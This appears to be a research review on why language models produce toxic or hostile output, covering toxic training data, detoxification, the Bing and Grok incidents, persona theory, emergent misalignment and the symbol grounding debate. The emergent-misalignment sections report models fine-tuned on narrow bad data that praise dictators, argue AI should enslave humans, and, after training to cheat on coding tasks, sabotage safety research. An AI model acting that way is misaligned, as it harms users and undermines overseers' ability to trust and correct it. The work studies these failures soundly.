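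At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (hidden from casual visitors). These documents were much more toxic than the rest. WebText, GPT-2's training data, doesn't record where each link appeared, so Gehman and colleagues looked for documents that were in both collections. They found at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, a banned one. Unreliable news sites also had a larger share of toxic pages than reliable ones, so some of the same sources supplied both falsehoods and abuse.

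Web datasets can also leave out some people's writing, which counting toxic pages doesn't show. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a huge dataset isn't necessarily a diverse one. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and their votes decided which pages went into WebText. Harassment also drives some people away from such sites, so a model may be trained on more text attacking a group than text by its members. Gehman and colleagues raised the same concern about relying on Reddit's votes. The skew in Reddit's users is well documented, but neither paper measured how much it changes what a model writes.

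### From a harmless opening to a toxic sentence

Gehman and colleagues tested how often models continue web text with toxic language. They took about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, with equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-2 did so for 88% and 48%.

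With 25 attempts, a small risk is enough to produce such numbers. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk q per continuation, GPT-2's result would mean

1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.48, so q ≈ 2.6%

The risk actually varied between prompts, which makes the true average somewhat higher.

The harmless prompts were also unusual. About half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were, so more than a third of the harmless prompts must have come from toxic sentences. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a language model of that name, points out that even the human continuations of mild prompts in this dataset are fairly toxic because of how the sentences were chosen. The 48% figure shows that GPT-2 could produce abusive text after a harmless opening, but it isn't the rate for everyday writing.

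Language models are trained to predict the next token, and a short prompt could come from many kinds of page, some of them abusive, so sampling will occasionally pick an abusive continuation. Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A quotation mark often introduces speech, and people swear more in speech than in reports.

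Once a text contains abuse, a model is more likely to add more. *GLaM* reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Gehman and colleagues found a very slight tendency the other way in the human-written sentences the prompts came from, where usually only one half of a toxic sentence was toxic. The way they chose the sentences may explain some of that, but the model still carried a prompt's tone forward more than the original writers did.

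### What the classifier gets wrong

All these numbers depend on Perspective. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time, but on 100 texts by GPT-2 they agreed only 80% of the time. At that level of agreement, Perspective is good enough for rough comparisons between models, but not for deciding whether a particular text is toxic.

Such classifiers also make systematic errors because they rely heavily on particular words. They overestimate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. They can miss contempt that contains no rude words, so a sentence such as "People from your background usually find this job too demanding" could easily get a low toxicity score.

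A developer who uses a classifier to clean the training data will therefore delete some harmless text by and about the targets of abuse. Bender and colleagues made a similar objection to lists of banned words, which also remove text in which gay and transgender people describe themselves. The resulting model may write fewer slurs but have learned less about these groups.

Perspective also changes over time, so a drop in toxicity scores between 2020 and 2026 could come from the classifier rather than the models. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, therefore rescored the output of older methods instead of copying published figures.

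### Should developers filter the data?

Gehman and colleagues tested whether cleaner training data reduces toxic output by giving GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of offensive words as the model wrote only reduced the share to 43%. Further training on toxic documents raised it from 48% to 77%, which is good evidence that the data causes the behaviour. But GPT-2 had already trained on WebText, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model never saw the toxic pages.

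Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch. They used Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

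Training on a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, which may explain some of this gain. The models got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose. Without further treatment, the added posts made the output more toxic, as expected, but the results were surprising after detoxification, which covers methods that make a model's output less toxic.

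The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

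Steering changes the network's activity while it generates text. Li and colleagues found the 30 attention heads whose activity best separated toxic text from other text, then shifted that activity in the non-toxic direction. Every treatment worked better on the model trained partly on 4chan posts. Steered output was least toxic when those posts made up 10% of the training data. Larger shares made it more toxic again, but still less toxic than the steered C4 model's output.

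The researchers' explanation is that a network stores a rare concept badly. It represents many concepts as directions in its activity and has to squeeze them into a limited number of dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction overlaps with no other. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the one for medicine, pushing the network away from toxicity would also push it most of that distance away from medicine. In a toy network with 12 patterns to store in 4 dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They infer that 4chan posts did the same for toxicity in Olmo. The evidence in the larger network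 is weaker, since classifiers that read toxicity from its attention heads improved by only about one percentage point on average.

Detoxification also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on such text from 2.62 to 3.23, which means its perplexity rose from about 14 to 25. The loss of the model trained only on C4 rose less, to 2.88. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison, because it left both models with almost the same loss (2.65 and 2.63), and the 4chan model was still less toxic. The best share of 4chan data might be very different in a model hundreds of times larger, and Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment.

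According to Li and colleagues, Shayne Longpre and colleagues also showed in 2023 that filtering out toxic pages made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Models can't easily write a substitute for the missing pages, either. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found that toxic text written by models uses a narrower set of insults than text written by people, and is less useful for training a program to rewrite abuse politely.

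The strongest argument for filtering pretraining data concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering gives such models safeguards that resist tampering. The filtering was meant to remove technical knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The result may not extend to rude language, because insults are short, common and easy to relearn from a few examples, whereas a model can't easily reconstruct a difficult procedure it has never seen.

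The two findings are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues' approach makes sense for a developer who controls the finished model and can detoxify it. If the developer releases the parameters and someone undoes the detoxification, the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two. Filtering looks like the better choice for dangerous knowledge, which a model doesn't need to recognise an insult.

### What post-training changes inside the model

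Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found that this training left the mechanism behind toxic output in place. The model became polite because its activity no longer triggered that mechanism. The change was reversible, which helps explain why a model that is polite in ordinary use can still produce abuse under unusual conditions.

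Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the parameters that such output depends on. They collected harmful answers from three open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, then gave each parameter W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, and the fraction measures how fast L changes as W changes. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus the score. If the score is negative, removing the parameter makes the harmful answer less likely, so the parameter contributed to that answer. The researchers kept the parameters that were important for ordinary tasks and set the most harmful of the rest to zero.

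Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 parameters. The models kept most of their other abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. Removing a similar number of random parameters did not have the same effect.

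The models used largely the same parameters to produce different kinds of harmful text. Removing the ones used to write malicious software also made the models much worse at writing hate speech. But the models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. Training them on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability, so the knowledge had remained in the network. Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful text and understanding why it is harmful depend on largely separate parameters.

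This separation seems to come from post-training. In most base models, the researchers could not reduce harmful answers much without damaging other abilities. They also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its stages of training. Early on, removing the parameters mainly made the model refuse more often. It wasn't until after preference training that removing them weakened the model's ability to produce harmful answers even when it couldn't refuse. Each stage also added more training of every kind, so this isn't a controlled test. If this interpretation is right, Lee and colleagues' account should add that post-training leaves the harmful ability in place but gathers part of it into a small set of parameters.

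These results concern harmful answers to harmful requests. Hate speech was one of five categories, and answers scored higher for being specific and useful, so a stray insult in an ordinary conversation might depend on other parameters. Orgad and colleagues also caution that their method is for studying models and is not yet a defence that developers could deploy.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked at the network's activity instead of its parameters. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differed by a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt, replaced the activity in one part of the network with activity from the harmless run, and measured

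indirect effect = |P − H| − |P* − H|

H is the set of next-token probabilities after the harmless prompt, P is the set after the harmful prompt, and P* is the set after the replacement. The bars stand for the total difference between two sets, which can't exceed 2. A positive result means the replacement brought the prediction closer to the one after the harmless prompt.

In six small models, the positive effects came mainly from late layers, and more from the parts that process each token separately than from the attention heads. The largest effects were around 0.15 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.25 in a 3-billion-parameter one, but only about 0.01 in one Llama model. A defence that steered the late layers improved results by about 4%.

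This is weak evidence about where abuse comes from, because "bomb" and "book" differ in topic as well as harmfulness. The replacement could make the next token less harmful just by changing the subject. In the bomb example, it changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter" in two late layers, and neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of instructions. The method also measures only one token. Orgad and colleagues studied whole answers and found that the relevant parameters were spread widely across the layers, while refusal was concentrated in a short run of layers. Ganguli and Moraffah may therefore have located part of the mechanism behind refusal.

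### How toxic are newer models?

Newer base models can still produce a lot of toxic text if the prompts invite it. Saglam and Kalogerias tested four models on three sets of prompts. The hard set contains prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had drawn extremely toxic text from all of the early models. AttaQ contains questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and BOLD ordinary sentence openings from Wikipedia. The table shows how often at least one of three short continuations was toxic.

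| Base model | Hard set | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

All three newer models did better than GPT-2 on ordinary openings. Llama and Gemma were nearly as bad as GPT-2 on the hard set, even though its prompts were chosen partly because a smaller GPT-2 had failed on them. Qwen did much better, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to its training data, its training method or something else.

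The sampling settings also have a large effect. The figures above come from a temperature of 0.1. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and sampled 25 continuations, Qwen's rate on the hard set rose from 29.5% to 63.7%.

The rates don't apply to commercial assistants, which are larger, have extensive post-training, and are rarely given half of a toxic sentence to complete. An assistant's rate should be far lower, but even a very low rate is noticeable when many people use it. *GLaM* notes that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for most products. At one in 10,000, a service that sends a million replies a day would still send about 100 toxic ones.

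## Why does an assistant trained to be polite sometimes turn hostile?

A single toxic reply can be an unlucky sample. But some chatbots have stayed hostile for many replies in a row, and chance is a poor explanation for that, because each reply would have to be another unlucky sample.

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Testers soon published conversations in which it argued with or threatened them. When one man asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told him he had not been a good user. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney (its internal code name), declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

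Microsoft wrote that month that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead the model to reply in a tone the company hadn't intended, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. It then limited each conversation to five questions. This explanation doesn't account for why the replies became resentful or lovesick in particular. Outsiders guessed that the model had received too little post-training, but that hasn't been confirmed.

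On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to posts on the social network X. xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to the software around the language model, not a change to the model itself. The update had restored old instructions and was active for 16 hours. After testing them, xAI blamed the instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these instructions made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, even extreme ones, when it should have refused.

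This explanation fits the timing, although it comes from the company and outsiders can't repeat its tests. It also explains only what triggered Grok's hostile replies. None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitism had to come from the posts Grok was answering and from what the model had learned in training.

### Predicting an author

A language model learns to predict text by many different people. To predict the next line of a forum argument, it helps to estimate who is writing and what mood they are in. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this idea into a theory that a base model simulates characters and has no character of its own. In this theory, the text so far determines which characters the model simulates, which would explain why a few lines of context can have such large effects.

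Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2023, describing a chatbot's replies as role play. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A model can answer the questions without having picked anything. If the user regenerates the model's final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that a model treats characters the same way, keeping many possibilities open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

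The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, extends this idea to post-training. It claims that a model is still simulating characters, or personas, after post-training, and that the Assistant is one of them. To predict how an assistant will behave in a new situation, one should therefore ask what sort of character the Assistant is. (Whether such a character has beliefs is a separate question.)

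### How a conversation turns

If a model predicts text by estimating its author, the chance of a hostile reply is

P(hostile) = Σ P(character | text) × P(hostile | character, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters who might be writing. Suppose there are only two, a patient assistant and a resentful one. At the start of the conversation, the patient assistant is 999 times as likely. It writes a hostile reply 0.1% of the time and the resentful one 40% of the time, so the total chance is about 0.14%.

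Now the user complains, and sampling happens to produce a slightly defensive reply. Suppose the resentful assistant is ten times as likely as the patient one to write such a reply. Once the reply is part of the text, it multiplies the odds of the resentful character over the patient one by ten, and the chance that the next reply is openly hostile rises to 0.5%. It rises to 3.7% after a second defensive reply and to 20% after a third. The numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't keep a list of two characters, but the example shows how a rare slip can lead to a lasting change. It also shows why limiting the length of conversations could help.

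Instructions given before a conversation starts can change what kind of author the model is likely to imitate. An instruction to reply like a human makes the model less likely to write as a careful AI assistant, and if the thread is full of antisemitic posts, the next human to post may well be another antisemite. This plausibly explains what happened to Grok, but nobody has published measurements from inside the model that would confirm it.

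Better evidence comes from other models. Marks and colleagues describe work by Christina Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' activity that indicates how strongly a model is acting as the Assistant. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant end made models seem to forget they were AI assistants. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved it the same way without any intervention, and the models then behaved less like assistants. The direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

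In another example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's chain of thought with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Stories and essays about AI taking over the world often use this goal as an example. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it, so the model probably borrowed the character of a dangerous AI from such texts.

### How complete is the persona account?

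Some of what assistants write doesn't sound like any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, although they would persuade no plausible person. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model simulating the Assistant badly. That may be right, but if any strange behaviour can be explained as bad simulation, almost no behaviour could count against the theory.

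They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the model might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. At the other, it might be a nonhuman agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop. In an intermediate case, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, it might learn to switch to whichever character kept the user talking, even if none of the characters had that aim.

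An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the preferences post-training gives the Assistant can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. They wrote a user's message that said it would give the model a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In variations of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle which picture is right, and they expect that much heavier post-training could make models less like personas.

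### Emergent misalignment

The persona account also predicts that training on a narrow set of bad examples could change the Assistant's whole character, if a model learns from an example by, in effect, inferring what sort of character would write it.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want.

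A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. People usually quote the 20% figure, but the 6% figure is a better guide to how broad the effect was.

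The most informative control in the experiment left the assistant's insecure code unchanged but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither this version nor a set of secure code had the same effect as the original data. The persona account explains this easily. Someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably careless or malicious, but giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helpful.

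Marks and colleagues report a similar result at Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These other behaviors disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked Claude to cheat.

The persona account fits these results, but someone could have used it to predict the opposite. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, so a model might have inferred that the Assistant was just a bad programmer. The account has to assume that the examples look deliberate, which nobody measured before the experiment. A later result is stronger evidence for the account. Training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The names point to an author from that period, and the model took on the author's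 other beliefs.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a feature they called "toxic persona" had become more active in emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening the feature made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them rarer. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, which suggests that the narrow training had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned.

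Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it.

### Looking for the characters in web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace these characters back to the web. They trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. All four models were affected, unlike most of those Schreiber and Goldstein tested, perhaps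 because advice resembles ordinary conversation more than code does. Vetter and colleagues used only one random seed, so they didn't test how consistent the effect was.

Researchers picked out 126 features that had changed during the harmful training and looked relevant, then strengthened them one at a time in models without that training. About a fifth of the features produced misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, is normally active when a user tries to talk a model into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, nearly twice the highest rate that harmful training had produced in the same model. This was by far the largest effect, and the strongest feature in the Qwen model reached only 16%. Features chosen at random had almost no effect.

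The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features. They used a public collection of similar pages because the developers haven't published the models' training data. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic blog posts. Many were opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. The search shows what kind of text activates these features, but not which pages the models learned them from.

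When Vetter and colleagues trained models on these documents, lightly edited and presented as answers to questions, at most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in the case with that rate about a third of all answers were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Training on questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of about 4%. So the content made a difference, but it had to be written as an assistant's answer. The researchers suggest that such training makes the model play a villain it already knows when it acts as the assistant, rather than teaching it a new one.

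They couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the question-and-answer form or on the style of text written by a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so the training text doesn't have to be written by a model. But the most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, which is hard for the persona account to explain because popular chemistry answers are unlikely to suggest a malicious persona.

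### What models read about AI

If the Assistant is a character, what a model has read about AI assistants might influence how that character behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added generated documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned.

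The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The first column covers scenarios like those in the added documents, and the second covers scenarios the documents didn't deal with.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Similar scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
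| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and worked better than removing the usual discussion of AI. The benefit persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI did slightly better than the usual one after post-training, much as the models trained partly on 4chan posts had responded better to detoxification. The models were small and chose between two written options, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would act on real tasks.

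Tice and colleagues report, though, that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI didn't protect models from emergent misalignment after narrow harmful training. The pretraining text therefore changed the Assistant's default behavior, but not how easily later training could change that behavior.

Misaligned text in pretraining may also affect how far later misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial data to control how much of a misaligned pattern appeared in pretraining. On a difficult task, more of that pattern made later misalignment spread further. The spread, relative to the effect on the narrow task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This doesn't contradict the result of Tice and colleagues, who tested whether extra good examples give protection, not whether extra bad ones do harm.

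### A character or a side effect?

A rival explanation of emergent misalignment, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also affect unrelated answers. The security-class control is hard to explain with the simplest version of this account, because learning to write the same insecure code should have had similar side effects whatever the user's reason for requesting it.

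Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, designed further tests to separate the two explanations, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same answer twice, once after being told that the speaker was reckless and once after being told that the speaker was cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the network's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for answers about four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and found that the differences lay along largely the same few directions, which were present before any harmful training. Nadaf calls these directions a persona subspace.

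Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing those persona directions from its activity. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. This suggests that broad misalignment isn't only a scattered side effect, since one small set of directions, found in advance, could be used to both prevent and produce it.

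Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have taken away the ability to play any bad character. When Nadaf removed them only after the harmful training had finished, misalignment fell by about a third, so it must also arise in some other way. The directions may not come from pretraining, because he extracted them from a model that had already been post-trained.

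Nadaf also compared harmful data on one subject with the same amount spread over four. If the model is drawing a conclusion about the author, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence than bad advice on one. Spreading the data raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than he expected from adding up the separate effects. But the rate of misaligned answers was not reliably higher (26.9% compared with 15.4%), and a broader version of the probability measure gave the opposite result.

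Some of his measurements support the by-product explanation. The first step of training on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but the first step on ordinary, harmless conversations moved it furthest. After full training, the model trained on the educational version gave at least as many misaligned answers as the one trained without the educational purpose, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. Nadaf concludes that most of the shift is a general drift from almost any further training, and that the inference about the author adds a small amount. This conclusion also fits the upvoted chemistry answers.

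Narrow training may undo some of a model's post-training, but it also makes the model behave differently from its base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect of narrow training as an erosion of safety training. If narrow training only undid post-training, misaligned models should behave like their base models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing how harmless the two were on the same questions. On the two larger sets of questions, most of the misaligned models differed reliably from the base model, and the correlation between their scores was only about 0.3.

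Training on insecure code can also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four large models answer a questionnaire about morality ten times as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so part of the increase was a side effect of training on code, whether secure or insecure.

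The models' answers also became less consistent, with consistency scores falling by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Small changes were more common after the secure code, while after the insecure code the same character more often gave clearly different answers to the same question. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't become worse at everything. This suggests that the harmful training did more than replace a good Assistant with a bad one, since that alone should have left the other 100 characters much the same.

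## Can a system trained on text alone mean anything by its words?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Someone who doubts that this answer means anything could be doubting that the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, that the chatbot means anything by it, or that the chatbot understands it.

Words can have a meaning that the person who produced them didn't intend or doesn't understand. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse has followed the message, although the doctor meant something else by it. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) gives the example of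 someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but understands none of them.

In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The Chinese Room

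The best-known argument against machine understanding dates from 1980, when the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a book of rules. People outside pass in notes in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to choose which characters to pass back. His replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

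Searle's argument assumes that running a program only means handling symbols by formal rules, and that the man does everything such a program does. Since the man doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that no computer could understand it just by running a program. A language model has billions of learned numbers instead of a rule book, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as programs with hand-written rules.

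The usual objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rules and the characters, would understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also held that adding cameras and microphones wouldn't help, because they would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his view.

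Searle's answer assumes that if the man can't find any understanding of Chinese in himself, there is none there. A defender of the systems reply can deny this. Using the memorised rules, the man could give sensible answers about a Chinese poem, but he couldn't say in English what the poem was about. There would seem to be two separate abilities in one head, and we could infer little from his ignorance of Chinese about what the rules achieve.

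The Chinese room story can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether the whole system understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* concludes more modestly that someone has to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that moves the symbols doesn't. Brains raise a similar problem, since no single neuron understands anything.

### The dictionary and the octopus

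In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast Searle's challenge as the "symbol grounding problem", which he thought could be solved. He asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own instead of one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face a similar problem, because each definition would lead only to more Chinese words.

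Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. Basic symbols would name kinds of objects and events that the system could recognise, and the rest would be combinations of these. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which he co-wrote, adds that a reader who already knows enough words in a dictionary can learn the others from their definitions. So a system wouldn't need to have seen everything it could talk about.

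Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and his solution combined such programs with neural networks. But people now apply the argument to networks trained on text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for instance, argues that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols, because the meaning of a word like "chair" comes from people's experience of the world.

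In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same kind of argument about language models with a story about an octopus, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) retell in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. The octopus learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land, but it has never seen the things they talk about. If it had to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help. Knowing which words usually appear near "coconut" wouldn't help either, because the octopus doesn't know what those words refer to.

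Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on a connection between words and things outside language. They also assume that text contains only form (the words and their arrangement) and that nobody can learn the connection from form alone. If all this is right, a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however large its training set.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

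The octopus clearly lacks something, since it can't find the coconut, but Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that it lacks meaning. Many meaningful words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", don't refer to anything you could point at. They argue that even a word for an ordinary object can't get its meaning from the things it refers to. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, but people would recognise these as stamps because they know roughly what a stamp does. You pay for it and attach it to a letter, and someone delivers the letter.

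This account is called conceptual role theory. It holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its connections to other concepts. When credit cards became a way of paying for things, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already connected to "payment". Similarly, most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still use the equation

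force = mass × acceleration

to reason about how the quantities are related.

A model could learn these connections from text because people used their concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity causes the movements. Whether a particular model has learned the right connections depends on its internal states, so we can't tell from its training objective.

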